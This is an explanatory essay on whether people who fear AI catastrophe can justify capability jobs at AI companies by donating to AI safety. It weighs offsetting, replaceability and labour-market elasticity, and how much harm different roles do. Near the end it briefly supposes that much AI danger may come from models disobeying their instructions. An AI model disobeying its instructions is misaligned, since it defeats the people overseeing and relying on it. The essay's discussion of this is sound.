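# Donating to AI safety to justify a job that advances AI

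## The argument and the people it concerns

Some people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe work for the companies that build it, and give part of what they earn to groups that try to make it safer. The usual defence is that the donations do more good than the job does harm. Bankers and oil engineers who give to charity have long had a similar defence. With AI, though, the job may increase the same danger that the donations may reduce, and the employee is often the person who fears that danger most.

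Suppose a software engineer thinks there is a real chance that AI systems will one day escape human control. A frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) offers her about $550,000 a year to make the training of its next models faster and more reliable. Much of this would come as equity (shares or share options). Her best offer outside the industry pays far less, and the difference is her surplus pay. She plans to take the AI job and give part of the money to AI safety. The figure is realistic. InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries*, a page of self-reported pay, listed $562,500 for a senior software engineer in April 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the company's staff costs at about $107,000 per worker a month, though staff costs are not quite the same as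 pay.

The engineer's job is capability work, defined broadly here as work that makes AI systems more powerful or brings in the money and computing power for doing so. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, says in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that the vast majority of jobs at these companies speed up progress, and it includes sales, marketing, fundraising and human resources as well as research. Her donation would pay for alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, or for governance work, which covers research, advocacy and policy on how to regulate and oversee AI. Capability work and safety work overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, counts as an alignment technique, but 80,000 Hours notes that it has arguably sped up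 the whole field. A gift to alignment research may therefore add slightly to the acceleration that the donor wanted to offset.

The argument against faster progress is that it leaves researchers and lawmakers less time to prepare for highly capable general systems, which the frontier companies are trying to build and nobody yet knows how to make safe. Competition makes this worse, since one company's advance may push its rivals to hurry. 80,000 Hours calls this argument very powerful but also gives reasons to doubt it. The world's stock of computing power may keep growing even if research slows down, so a delay now could lead to a more abrupt and more dangerous jump later (a "hardware overhang"). And if one company is much more careful than the others, it might be safer for that company to stay ahead. An engineer who is fully convinced by these replies has no harm to make up for and needs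 no donation to defend her job, so the argument for donating matters to people who reject the replies or only partly accept them.

The plan resembles earning to give, which means choosing a job mainly for its pay and donating a large part of it. But in *Earning to give*, 80,000 Hours adds the condition that the worker must believe the job is morally neutral or positive. Its main example is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google who gave away about half of his pay. A table lists a $250,000 salary, $125,000 in donations and a "neutral" direct impact from the work. The engineer with the AI offer believes the work is harmful, so unlike Kaufman, she also has to justify the harm.

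### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The job does some harm, because it adds to capability work and so raises the risk of a catastrophe, if only slightly.
2. Much of that harm would happen anyway, because someone else would do the work if the engineer declined it.
3. The donation does more good than the remaining harm.
4. No better option is open to the engineer.
5. Doing harm in this way, alongside a greater good, is morally permissible.

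Therefore, the engineer may take the job.

Premise 1 is an unusual admission for a job applicant to make. Premise 2 is about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise, and in particular about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gave this reasoning its academic form. The argument would not need premise 2 if the gift outweighed all the harm of the job, because it would then not matter who else might have taken it. In practice premise 2 matters a good deal, since it reduces the harm that the gift has to exceed. It is also in some tension with the size of the salary, because a company that pays $550,000 for an engineer presumably does not think that the next applicant would do just as well.

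Premise 3 also requires comparing the engineer's donations with what would have happened otherwise. She might have donated some of her salary from the other job too, so only the extra she gives counts in favour of the AI job. The recipient may also gain less than she gives. If another donor sees her gift and cuts back, some of her money in effect goes to whatever that donor supports instead, which donors call funging.

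A plan that does more good than harm may still be worse than another plan. Premise 4 is easy to forget because doing more good than harm already sounds good enough. The engineer might be able to do alignment research herself, or to earn nearly as much in a harmless trade and donate from that. In the second case, the AI job would do harm and add almost nothing to her donations. Someone who thinks that morality often lets people do less than the best may find premise 4 too demanding. Perhaps it is when all the options are harmless. But harm is much harder to excuse when another option would achieve the same good without it.

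Premise 5 is an ethical claim, so no estimate of risk or of a charity's results could establish it. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. For this reason, 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* treats whether a job is net positive and whether it is permissible as separate questions. The engineer differs from the surgeon in that she intends no harm, her share in any catastrophe would be tiny and uncertain, and the people at risk include herself. These differences may well matter, but it takes an ethical argument to show that they do. If premise 3 fails, she can try to repair it by giving more, but philosophers disagree about whether a larger gift can do anything to support premise 5.

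### Three claims about the donation

Suppose a friend challenges the engineer about her work, and she answers that she gives half her pay to AI safety. The friend might have meant that her work makes the world worse, that it is wrong, or that her salary has swayed her opinions. Her answer seems to address all three complaints, which is probably why people confuse them. But it makes a different claim in response to each, and each claim needs different evidence.

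The net-benefit claim is that the job and the donation together do more good than harm. To support it, the engineer needs premises 1 to 3, with rough estimates of how much one worker adds to the risk, how much of that a replacement would have added, and how much the donation removes. The estimates must be in the same unit so she can compare them. They will be very uncertain, and she has an obvious interest in how they turn out. Still, the claim is empirical, so better information about AI companies and charities would bear on it. It doesn't settle whether she has done anything wrong.

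Offsetting means doing a separate good act, at least as beneficial as a harmful act is harmful, in order to make the harmful act permissible. *Moral offsetting*, an entry on the EA Forum, describes it as undoing wrongs in one area by giving to charities in that area or by other altruistic acts. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The entry's reading list includes two pieces that apply the idea to AI subscriptions rather than jobs. Jeffrey Ladish wrote about donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions in March 2023, and Michael Dickens asked in October 2025 what it costs to offset a subscription to a language model.

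The familiar model for this argument is carbon offsetting. A traveller who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and pays to keep more than a tonne out of the air leaves the climate no worse than before. MacAskill thinks most people find this acceptable because some people gain and nobody loses. The engineer would have to show that her case is similar enough to the traveller's. Her work may bring dangerous systems slightly sooner, while her donation pays for research that may not succeed. Both affect the chance of a catastrophe, but they do so in different ways, and it is at least unclear that one undoes the other.

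The offsetting claim can be true only if the plan does at least as much good as harm, so it is false if the net-benefit claim is badly wrong. But someone can accept the net-benefit claim and reject the offsetting claim, by granting that the engineer's plan does good on the whole and still insisting that it is wrong, as with the surgeon. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, does not need offsetting as a separate idea. On that view, the engineer should pick the option with the best results, and if that is the AI job with a donation, there is no wrong for the donation to cancel.

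A third claim is that giving away surplus pay protects the engineer's judgement. High pay can make it hard to leave a company, or even to notice that one ought to. 80,000 Hours calls this "golden handcuffs" and reports that some people do not leave as soon as they think they should. If the engineer lives on what the outside job would have paid her and gives away the rest, resigning would not lower her standard of living, and she may find it easier to see the company as it is. To support this claim, she must show that the money she would otherwise keep is what would sway her judgement, and that her way of giving removes that influence. Neither is certain, since she might grow fond of being a large donor or feel that the groups she funds depend on her staying.

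Shares complicate the matter further, because employees gain from the company's success until they sell or donate them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, an employee who moved to the company from a large charitable funder promised to stay financially comfortable with leaving and with the equity losing value, but conceded "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why anyone in that position should feel comfortable taking equity at all.

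This last claim depends on how much the engineer gives up, and hardly at all on what the money achieves. Giving her whole surplus to an opera house might make her less dependent on her salary, though it would do nothing about AI. Giving a tenth of her pay to a very good research group might in principle outweigh the harm of her job and still leave her judgement just as exposed to the influence of her salary.

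### Where the idea came from

The idea of earning more in order to give more is old. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers in the 18th century to gain all they could without hurting their neighbour and to give all they could, and Friedrich Engels worked in textile management to support Karl Marx. The modern version grew out of philosophers' arguments that people in rich countries should give far more than they do. William MacAskill credits Peter Unger with briefly suggesting something similar in 1996, and Longterm Wiki's *Earning to give* names Peter Singer and 80,000 Hours among those who made the strategy prominent. Ben Todd and MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011. According to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, the organisation strongly emphasised earning to give in its early years and has favoured direct work, such as research and policy, since about 2015.

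The first test case came from finance, where MacAskill discussed a trader who donates the proceeds of speculation that makes wheat prices less stable and so harms the global poor. Sam Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give. The exchange collapsed in 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. By then, people were already debating the argument as it applied to AI. In a forum thread of March 2023, *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, one participant called earning to give through capability work "even more reprehensible" than stealing from FTX customers and donating the money. That view is extreme, but it shows that some people who share the engineer's fears strongly reject her defence.

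### Who faces the choice in late 2026

The clearest cases are at the frontier companies. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, so many of them will already know the argument. Staff at these companies also have the money to act on it. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had sold $14 billion in shares. More sales may follow now that Anthropic has gone public, although Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until next spring.

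Some staff at these companies do alignment research or security work, and for them premise 1 may be false. If their work lowers the risk, their donations have no harm from the job to offset. But they cannot assume that it does, because 80,000 Hours calls it very controversial which alignment research has reduced risk and which has increased it.

People outside the frontier companies face this choice too. 80,000 Hours says many of the same considerations apply to AI work at large technology firms such as Apple and Amazon, at new AI companies that may become leaders, and at makers of AI hardware such as Nvidia. A chip designer does not train models, but a faster chip can help every company that buys it. Staff who build data centres for a cloud company are in a similar position. Their contribution is harder to trace than the engineer's, but it is not necessarily smaller.

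Many AI start-ups build products on top of other companies' models. People generally think this work does less to hasten the most dangerous systems, though successful products attract investment, which pays for faster research. The pay is often lower too. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the median base salary offered to software engineers at venture-backed start-ups was $200,000, and that some new computer science graduates were getting offers above $300,000. An engineer at such a firm probably has less harm to offset and less money to donate.

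People who have worked in the industry for some years face a slightly different question from the engineer with a new offer. Staying will not undo any harm their past work did. They can donate the shares they already own whether they stay or resign, so a plan to donate those shares is no argument for keeping the job. Only the further pay and equity they would earn by staying, and would actually donate, can count in favour of it.

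## Whether someone else would do the job anyway

Premise 2 of the engineer's argument is that much of the harm would happen without her because someone else would do the work. MacAskill developed this reasoning for graduates who wanted to do good with their careers. He first used it to show that charity jobs achieve less than they seem to, and later in the paper he applied it to jobs that do harm.

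### MacAskill's case for earning and giving

MacAskill's example is Sophie, a graduate with two offers. She can work for a charity as a doctor in the developing world, earning an average of $50,000 a year over her career, or take a lucrative job paying $150,000 and give away two thirds of it. Either way she lives on $50,000. Most people would call the first career the ethical one, usually because it "makes a difference". He thinks that by this standard she should take the lucrative job.

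MacAskill argues that her donations of $100,000 a year would pay for two charity workers, one to do what she would have done and one more. She could also give the money to the best cause she can find, whereas charity workers can only work for a charity that hires them. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good for the same money as the median one. Donations are also easy to redirect if she changes her mind about which cause matters most, as she should expect to do over thirty years.

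The fourth argument is replaceability. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so without her the charity would hire a slightly less able doctor, who might save nine. Her contribution is then one life a week. If she turned down the lucrative job, someone else would take that too, but they would probably give very little away, so almost all the good her donations do would not happen without her.

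MacAskill thinks that these advantages multiply. He guesses, conservatively in his view, that a typical graduate could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He also assumes that half the good she would have done there would have happened without her. On these assumptions, she does 40 times as much good by donating (2 × 10 × 2). This supports what he calls the Weak Claim, that it is typically better to donate from a well-paid and morally innocuous career than to work for a charity. He calls a career "innocuous" if there is no strong objection to it apart from its consequences.

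Most of the 40 comes from the factor of ten, which may not apply to the AI engineer. If she could join the research group she would otherwise fund, the 40 drops to 4. If the group would also struggle to find anyone else as good, the 4 falls towards 2. MacAskill's case for donating instead of doing the work is much weaker for someone with scarce skills in the field she wants to help.

In the Strong Claim, MacAskill extends the argument to what he calls morally controversial careers, such as petrochemicals, the arms industry and some kinds of finance. He argues that donating from one of these is often better than donating from an innocuous career that pays less. He does not defend "reprehensible" careers, such as working as a hit man or a child trafficker. By "better" he means only what a person has most altruistic reason to do, and he sets aside what anyone is obliged to do.

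### The petrochemical engineer

The obvious objection to the Strong Claim is that it allows a surgeon to kill one patient to save five. MacAskill replies that harmful careers often differ from this case because so many people want the jobs.

Suppose a petrochemical company offers Sophie more than she could earn anywhere else. The company adds to carbon emissions, which harm everyone in the world a little, including some people not yet born. But if she declines, another engineer will take the job and the company will probably emit just as much. In that case taking the job makes nobody worse off, and her donations help some people. She might also reduce emissions a little, because she cares about the climate and the typical petroleum engineer does not. MacAskill says that if the world's worst-off people understood this, every one of them would ask her to take the job.

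This defence works only if she does no more harm than her replacement would have done, and harms the same people. MacAskill compares her to Jim, a traveller in a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. An army captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the twentieth. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, so Jim leaves nobody worse off.

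Many jobs fail this test because a different worker would have harmed different people. The trader who speculates on wheat makes different trades from her replacement, and so hurts some people he would not have hurt. For such jobs MacAskill offers another condition, that the harm must be a side effect she foresees but does not intend. How much good her donations must do then depends on how much harm she does compared with her replacement. If she does less harm than he would, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and the job would be preferable even if it paid no more than a harmless job. If she does as much harm or more, she is like a pilot who bombs an arms factory to end a war early, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Most people would not accept the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others, so her donations must do far more good than her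 work does harm.

MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to taking such a job because of the harm it does has to explain why almost everyone admires Schindler.

The carbon comparison suits the AI engineer in one respect. A catastrophe caused by AI might harm nearly everyone, so it may not matter much that her replacement would have worked on slightly different things. But an oil company's emissions probably depend little on which engineer it hires. The AI engineer's job is to make training faster and more reliable, so if she is better at it than the runner-up, she does more of what she fears. To do less harm than the runner-up, as Schindler did, she would have to work badly on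 purpose, which would mean deceiving her employer and probably losing her $550,000 salary before long. So if she is better than the runner-up, she is in the bomber pilot's position and needs a donation that does far more good than her extra harm.

Critics also say the argument justifies too much. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, objects that replaceability would permit anything, from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb, as long as someone equally qualified is willing to do it. MacAskill rules out reprehensible careers, partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to pursue one. The post replies that people who do terrible things usually think of themselves as good, citing the drug lord Pablo Escobar, who built houses and schools.

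In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that what a replacement would have done matters for a banker, who at most contributes to indirect harm through a larger system, but not for a hit man, who violates someone's rights directly. The post's author replied with an example of ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill by itself. Capability work seems to fall on the banker's side of Chappell's distinction. Still, the ten poisoners are uncomfortably similar to a company in which each engineer adds a little to a danger that none of them could create alone. The clearest difference is that the poisoners want their victim dead.

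### George the chemist

Bernard Williams's best-known objection to this kind of reasoning appears in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. He wants George to take the job partly because he knows it would otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

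Few cases could support replaceability better than George's. He knows who would replace him and that the rival would do more harm, so the argument for taking the job works even without a donation. Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, implies that he should obviously accept. Williams thinks that answer is wrong. He thinks the utilitarian answer in Jim's case is probably right, but not obviously so.

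Williams's reason is that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. For a utilitarian, George is just as responsible for the research he could have prevented as for any he carries out. What he ought to do therefore depends on his rival's plans, and he could act on his principles if the rival were lazier. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments on which he has built his life, and Williams argues that it is absurd to expect him to drop it whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation. This demand is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity", because it separates him from the convictions that his actions come from. Including George's distress in the calculation would not help, because once he treats his conviction as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's feelings, he has already stopped treating it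 as a conviction.

According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a page of notes for an ethics course, the philosopher Jonathan Glover defends the consequentialist answer in cases like George's. By contrast, Cholbi's *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs* counts developing ever more lethal biological weapons among the jobs that are wrong in themselves. If so, the rival's zeal would presumably make no difference to whether George should take the job.

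MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but replies that most people who earn to give are not like him. Many have no deep commitment against the industry they would work in, especially if they are young and still working out what they believe. A climate campaigner who could not bear to work for an oil company might not mind finance. Other people have such a commitment but base it on a mistake. The campaigner probably dislikes oil companies because she cares about people and the environment. If she could protect them better by working for an oil company and donating, integrity requires her to get over her dislike. Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it for Marx's sake, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

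The first of these replies is little help to the AI engineer, who is considering the donation because she fears what the industry is doing. She could take the advice given to the campaigner and work in another high-paying industry, but then she would not need to justify a job in AI.

Whether the second reply helps her depends on what she is committed to. If she only wants the catastrophe not to happen, refusing a job that made it less likely would be a mistake. But she may also be committed to not helping to build dangerous AI herself. Williams similarly asks, about Jim, how far an objection to killing people is just an objection to their being killed. For many people it is surely more than that. And even if the engineer cares only about the outcome, MacAskill's reply helps her only if her plan lowers the risk, so she still needs the estimates. The comparison with Engels is also a little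 too favourable to her, because his work for one firm can hardly have delayed communism, while hers adds directly to what she wants to slow down.

The engineer could earn a good living elsewhere, while George has little to choose from except the weapons job and unemployment. Williams admits that his example limits the choices arbitrarily. But if George may not take the job even to relieve his family, the engineer can hardly plead necessity. Her defence has to rest mostly on her donation, which has no counterpart in George's case.

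MacAskill also considers the risks that people who hate their work will burn out, that altruists will lack the ruthlessness some lucrative jobs require, and that rich colleagues will gradually persuade a donor to keep her money. He suggests trying a lucrative job for a year or two to see whether these problems arise, since it is fairly easy to move to a charity afterwards. A trial has an added drawback for the AI engineer, though, because she does capability work during it.

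### How many jobs one worker adds

The argument so far assumes that someone else would take the job. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* assumed the same about investment banking, where many people want each of the top jobs. It concluded that taking such a job does some harm, but much less than one might first guess.

In his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, used "Simple Analysis" to mean comparing a worker with whoever would replace her. He criticised this method for ignoring that the replacement usually leaves another job empty, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. He called this the Iteration Effect and argued for a "Sophisticated Analysis" that considers every step. He still thought that the consequences of a job, correctly worked out, usually settle which career is ethically preferable.

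Suppose the engineer declines, and the AI company hires someone from a rival. The rival then hires from a chip maker, and the chip maker takes a graduate who would otherwise have written software for a bank. The AI industry has as many people as before, though one of them is less experienced. If the chip maker finds nobody suitable, however, the industry is one person short, even though the company found someone else to do the job. If the engineer fears faster progress everywhere, the effect on the whole industry matters. If she thinks some companies are much more careful than others, it also matters which one loses a worker.

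80,000 Hours, which had done most to spread the argument, backed away from it in 2015. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* explains that a worker's true impact is less than it appears, but nobody knows how much less, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The first choice may also be much better than the second, and the person she displaces will have effects elsewhere. There is also a moral objection, because most non-consequentialists think it wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man is about to do it anyway. 80,000 Hours apologised for past statements that were too simple and had served as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It still held that the money such workers donate would very likely not have gone to charity otherwise, because so few people give away 30% or more of their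 income.

Economics offers a rough way to measure how much less. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many extra jobs come into being when one more person is willing to do a certain kind of work. The newcomer pushes the wage down very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and some other workers respond by leaving for different work. The number of extra jobs depends on which response is stronger:

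extra jobs = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

The demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers increase their hiring when the wage falls by 1%, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of willing workers shrinks. If demand elasticity is 1 and supply elasticity is 2, a newcomer adds 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third of a job. In a market of 10,000 engineers who each earn $550,000, she would lower the wage by one part in 30,000, or about $18. At the lower wage, employers would add one third of a job, and the equivalent of two thirds of an existing worker would leave.

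The $18 and two-thirds figures are averages, since nobody hires or resigns over $18 and a person either leaves a job or stays. A thousand extra engineers would clearly affect hiring, so on average each has a thousandth of that effect, even if most have none and a few lead a company to create a new post. One person's choice therefore makes a difference on average. If 900 worried engineers all take AI jobs because someone else would do the work anyway, and each adds a third of a job on average, together they add 300 jobs.

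If the two elasticities are equal, the newcomer adds half a job. The economics article guesses that she adds less than half in banking and consultancy, where people can easily move to other work, and more than half in charities, where workers care about the cause and are slow to leave. MacAskill assumed that half the good Sophie would do at a charity would happen without her. That is the highest share the article's guess allows, so his example may understate the difference she would make there. However, few elasticities have been measured for single industries, and the article warns that the answer may vary a great deal between industries.

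Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, thinks that the number of workers added when one person takes a job is often close to one, because some companies hire everyone who is good enough instead of filling a fixed number of posts. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, where a new recruit takes nobody's place. Paul Christiano replied that the standard for "good enough" rises as a field gets more crowded, so the ordinary economic answer is roughly right in the long run. Todd, also replying to Kuhn, put the usual figure between 0.2 and 0.8. Christiano is probably right about the long run, but someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years should care more about the short run, when the standard may not have had time to rise.

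The formula treats all workers as equally productive. Suppose instead that the people the engineer pushes out of the industry are each 80% as productive as she is. The industry gains her work but loses two thirds of a person at 80%, or about 53% of what she does, so the net addition is about 47% of her work instead of 33%. If they are only half as productive, the net addition is 67%. So even if she pushes out two thirds of a worker, well over half of the harm her work appears to do may remain.

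### AI companies in 2026

Without measured elasticities for AI engineers, the best available evidence is how much companies pay and how they hire. Pay of more than half a million dollars suggests that good candidates are scarce. The engineer's best offer outside the industry is far lower, and if the same is true of her colleagues, a small fall in AI pay would drive hardly any of them out. The supply elasticity in the formula would then be low, which would bring the number of extra jobs closer to one. The surplus pay that makes a large donation possible is therefore evidence that she is hard to replace.

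High pay is not conclusive evidence that an engineer would be hard to replace, since pay can be high for other reasons. Some employers pay more than they need to in order to attract and keep good staff. They may then have more qualified applicants than jobs, so one more applicant may not increase the number of people they employ. Part of the package may also reflect a rise in the company's share price, which is little evidence of her skills. MacAskill also points out that controversial jobs can pay more because fewer people want them. But if pay is high because many people refuse to do the work, their refusal makes each worker more expensive for the company, and an engineer who overcomes her scruples weakens that effect.

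She can ask a potential employer what it would do if it could not hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggested in its 2015 article. A post that has been open for six months counts against premise 2, and a runner-up who could start on Monday supports it. Accountants and recruiters can work in almost any industry, so an AI company can probably replace them easily. The premise is much weaker for someone who knows how to keep a very large training run going, and weaker still if she already works at the company and knows its systems.

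The AI engineer should apply the same reasoning to the alternatives as to the AI job. Cholbi uses replaceability to excuse people from taking good jobs. In his example, Gina may turn down a post lobbying for a drug that would save newborn babies, partly because several of her classmates could do it just as well. The engineer might say the same about alignment research. But if safety groups are looking for the same rare skills as AI companies, she cannot assume that she is hard to replace at the company but easy to replace at a safety group.

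The effect of taking the job also depends on who would otherwise get it. George's rival was keener than George, and MacAskill assumes that the typical petroleum engineer does not care about the climate. These assumptions are harder to apply to a company like Anthropic, where many staff have close ties to effective altruism. The runner-up for the AI engineer's job may share her fears and may also donate. If she would give $150,000 a year from this salary, and the runner-up would have given $50,000 more with the job than without it, only $100,000 of her donation is a gain from hiring her instead. At a company whose staff worry less about AI, the runner-up is more likely to resemble George's rival.

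Even there, her concern for safety helps only if the job gives her decisions in which it matters. She might report a problem that someone else would ignore, but much of the work of speeding up training may offer few such chances. Without them she could still do extra harm, because she may be better at the job than the person she displaced, and in capability work better performance is harmful. For this reason, 80,000 Hours was wrong to argue, in its early article on banking, that a worker with no free choices to make does no harm by being there.

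AI systems now write much of the code at frontier companies, so if she declines the job, her team might give more of the work to AI agents instead of hiring someone else. If agents can do the whole job, the company loses little without her, and premise 2 looks strong. But if her job is to decide what the agents should do and to catch mistakes that would ruin a training run, AI may make her harder to replace. Suppose her team would complete ten experiments a month with her in charge and nine with the runner-up. If agents let either of them run ten times as many, the difference grows from one experiment a month to ten.

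AI also makes the elasticity formula less reliable. If a company can easily use either engineers or AI, it will respond strongly to a change in engineers' pay. Its demand elasticity is therefore high, and the formula implies that one more willing engineer adds nearly a whole job. But she may be doing work that AI would otherwise have done, and then the company produces hardly anything more. 80,000 Hours noted in its economics article that an industry's output is what ultimately matters, and that the number of jobs is only a rough guide to it.

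For now, the AI engineer's $550,000 salary is some evidence that she would be doing work AI can't do much more cheaply, because otherwise the company would probably not pay that much. If agents later learn to do that work, she will add less harm by staying, but her pay, and therefore her donation, will probably fall too.

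## How much harm one job in AI does

Even if the engineer has worked out that taking the job would add half a worker to the industry, she still needs to know how much harm a worker does. It could be a lot or almost nothing, and some people at AI companies think their work makes the world safer.

### Four routes to greater risk

The most obvious route is faster research. If the engineer helps find a better way to train models, her company can build an equally capable model with less computing power, or a more capable one with the same amount. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research group Epoch AI calls this software progress, and includes both better training data and better algorithms. It thinks the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls several-fold every year.

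A job can also advance AI by bringing in money. A company whose products sell well can buy more chips and attract more investors. A salesperson who never works on a model may win a large contract that pays for part of the next training run.

Progress at one company can also make its rivals hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google treated it as an emergency and put far more effort into its own language models. But 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies compete for the same chips, staff and investment, so one company's gain may sometimes hold another back.

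The fourth route to harm is through the engineer's skills. She will learn how to manage very large training runs, teach some of this to new colleagues, and perhaps take it to a rival or a start-up, as a group of OpenAI staff did when they left to start Anthropic in 2021. This harm can continue long after she resigns, but so can some good, because safety groups also need people with her experience.

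All four routes leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems. An engineer might also help build the system that causes a catastrophe. That risk depends on which company builds such a system first, so she avoids it if her firm never catches up with the leaders, though her work may still make them hurry.

### How the harm depends on the role

People who research new training methods contribute to harm directly through the first route, and through the third if they publish or if rivals copy them. The people who prepare the data may contribute just as much. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Their models were much smaller than frontier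 models, so the ratio may be different at a large company. Still, a job cleaning training data isn't necessarily harmless just because other people design the models.

The engineer's offer is for infrastructure work, which is easy to underrate. As chips get faster and companies spread training over more of them, it takes a lot of work just to keep the chips busy. If a company uses its chips as efficiently this year as last, but has far more of them, an outsider will see growth in computing power and no progress in software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this view misses a lot of innovation by people in jobs like hers. Her offer is almost exactly the kind of job, making the training of very large models more efficient, that 80,000 Hours told people in 2023 to avoid unless they felt "awesome" about the company being a force for good.

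Its current advice, last revised in August 2024, applies the same test to most other jobs at frontier companies. Sales and fundraising staff help speed up AI progress by bringing in money, and recruiters also help by bringing in researchers. A recruiter who fills ten research posts that would otherwise have stayed empty may well speed up progress more than any one of those researchers.

80,000 Hours thinks that fine-tuning a finished model does less to hasten dangerous systems than training the next one. This may have been truer in 2024 than it is now. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A model that writes better code can speed up AI research, so the harm done by a job on that stage is probably closer to that of a research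 job than a sales job.

Safety research, some governance work and information security are the main exceptions. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the best anywhere for reducing the risk, even at a company that makes things worse overall. It guesses that securing powerful systems against theft is useful at any company, but that communications work for an irresponsible company is not. Safety research can still increase a company's revenue, since customers will pay more for a model that does what they ask. Job titles are not always a reliable guide either, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety work.

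Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced this problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, when they tried to define capability work for a possible limit on computing power. They exempted some narrow safety work and product development, but thought the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They preferred to count some harmless work as capability work rather than miss some that speeds up AI. An employee judging her own job has a reason to undercount her capability work, so she would be wise to lean toward overcounting it as well.

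Chip designers and data-centre builders have little say over whether careful or careless companies benefit from their work. They also cannot easily use the hardware overhang as an excuse, because their own work increases the world's computing power.

Jobs at companies that only apply AI do the least harm. 80,000 Hours lists these companies among the alternatives to a frontier company, provided they do not advance the field as a whole. But a start-up that pays OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model adds to that company's revenue. An engineer there could start by estimating how much her work increases what the start-up pays.

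### Whether the work is harmful at all

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the funder Open Philanthropy after about seven years and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thought Anthropic itself might well play an important part in such a disaster, and that no company had an adequate plan to prevent one.

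He went because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. The values that developers give to very capable models could matter a great deal, he was unusually well suited to working on them, and after years of writing about AI companies from a distance he wanted to see one up close. He admitted that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, which better instructions would not prevent.

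Carlsmith also thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, even though it adds to the AI race. In his view, a leading company can study the most capable models, share evidence of danger, set an example to other companies and support regulation with some authority. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he said a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he was less sure of his conclusion than he would like. He was also wary of relying on the company to do good things that would cripple its business.

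Carlsmith thought his own job could still be worth doing even if Anthropic turned out to do more harm than good. As a first approximation, someone who joins an organisation strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. A person whose own work pushes in a better direction can be an exception. This applies much more to Carlsmith than to the engineer, because he would be trying to change how the models behave, while she would be helping the company train them faster. Whether her job does good or harm therefore depends almost entirely on the company's overall effect.

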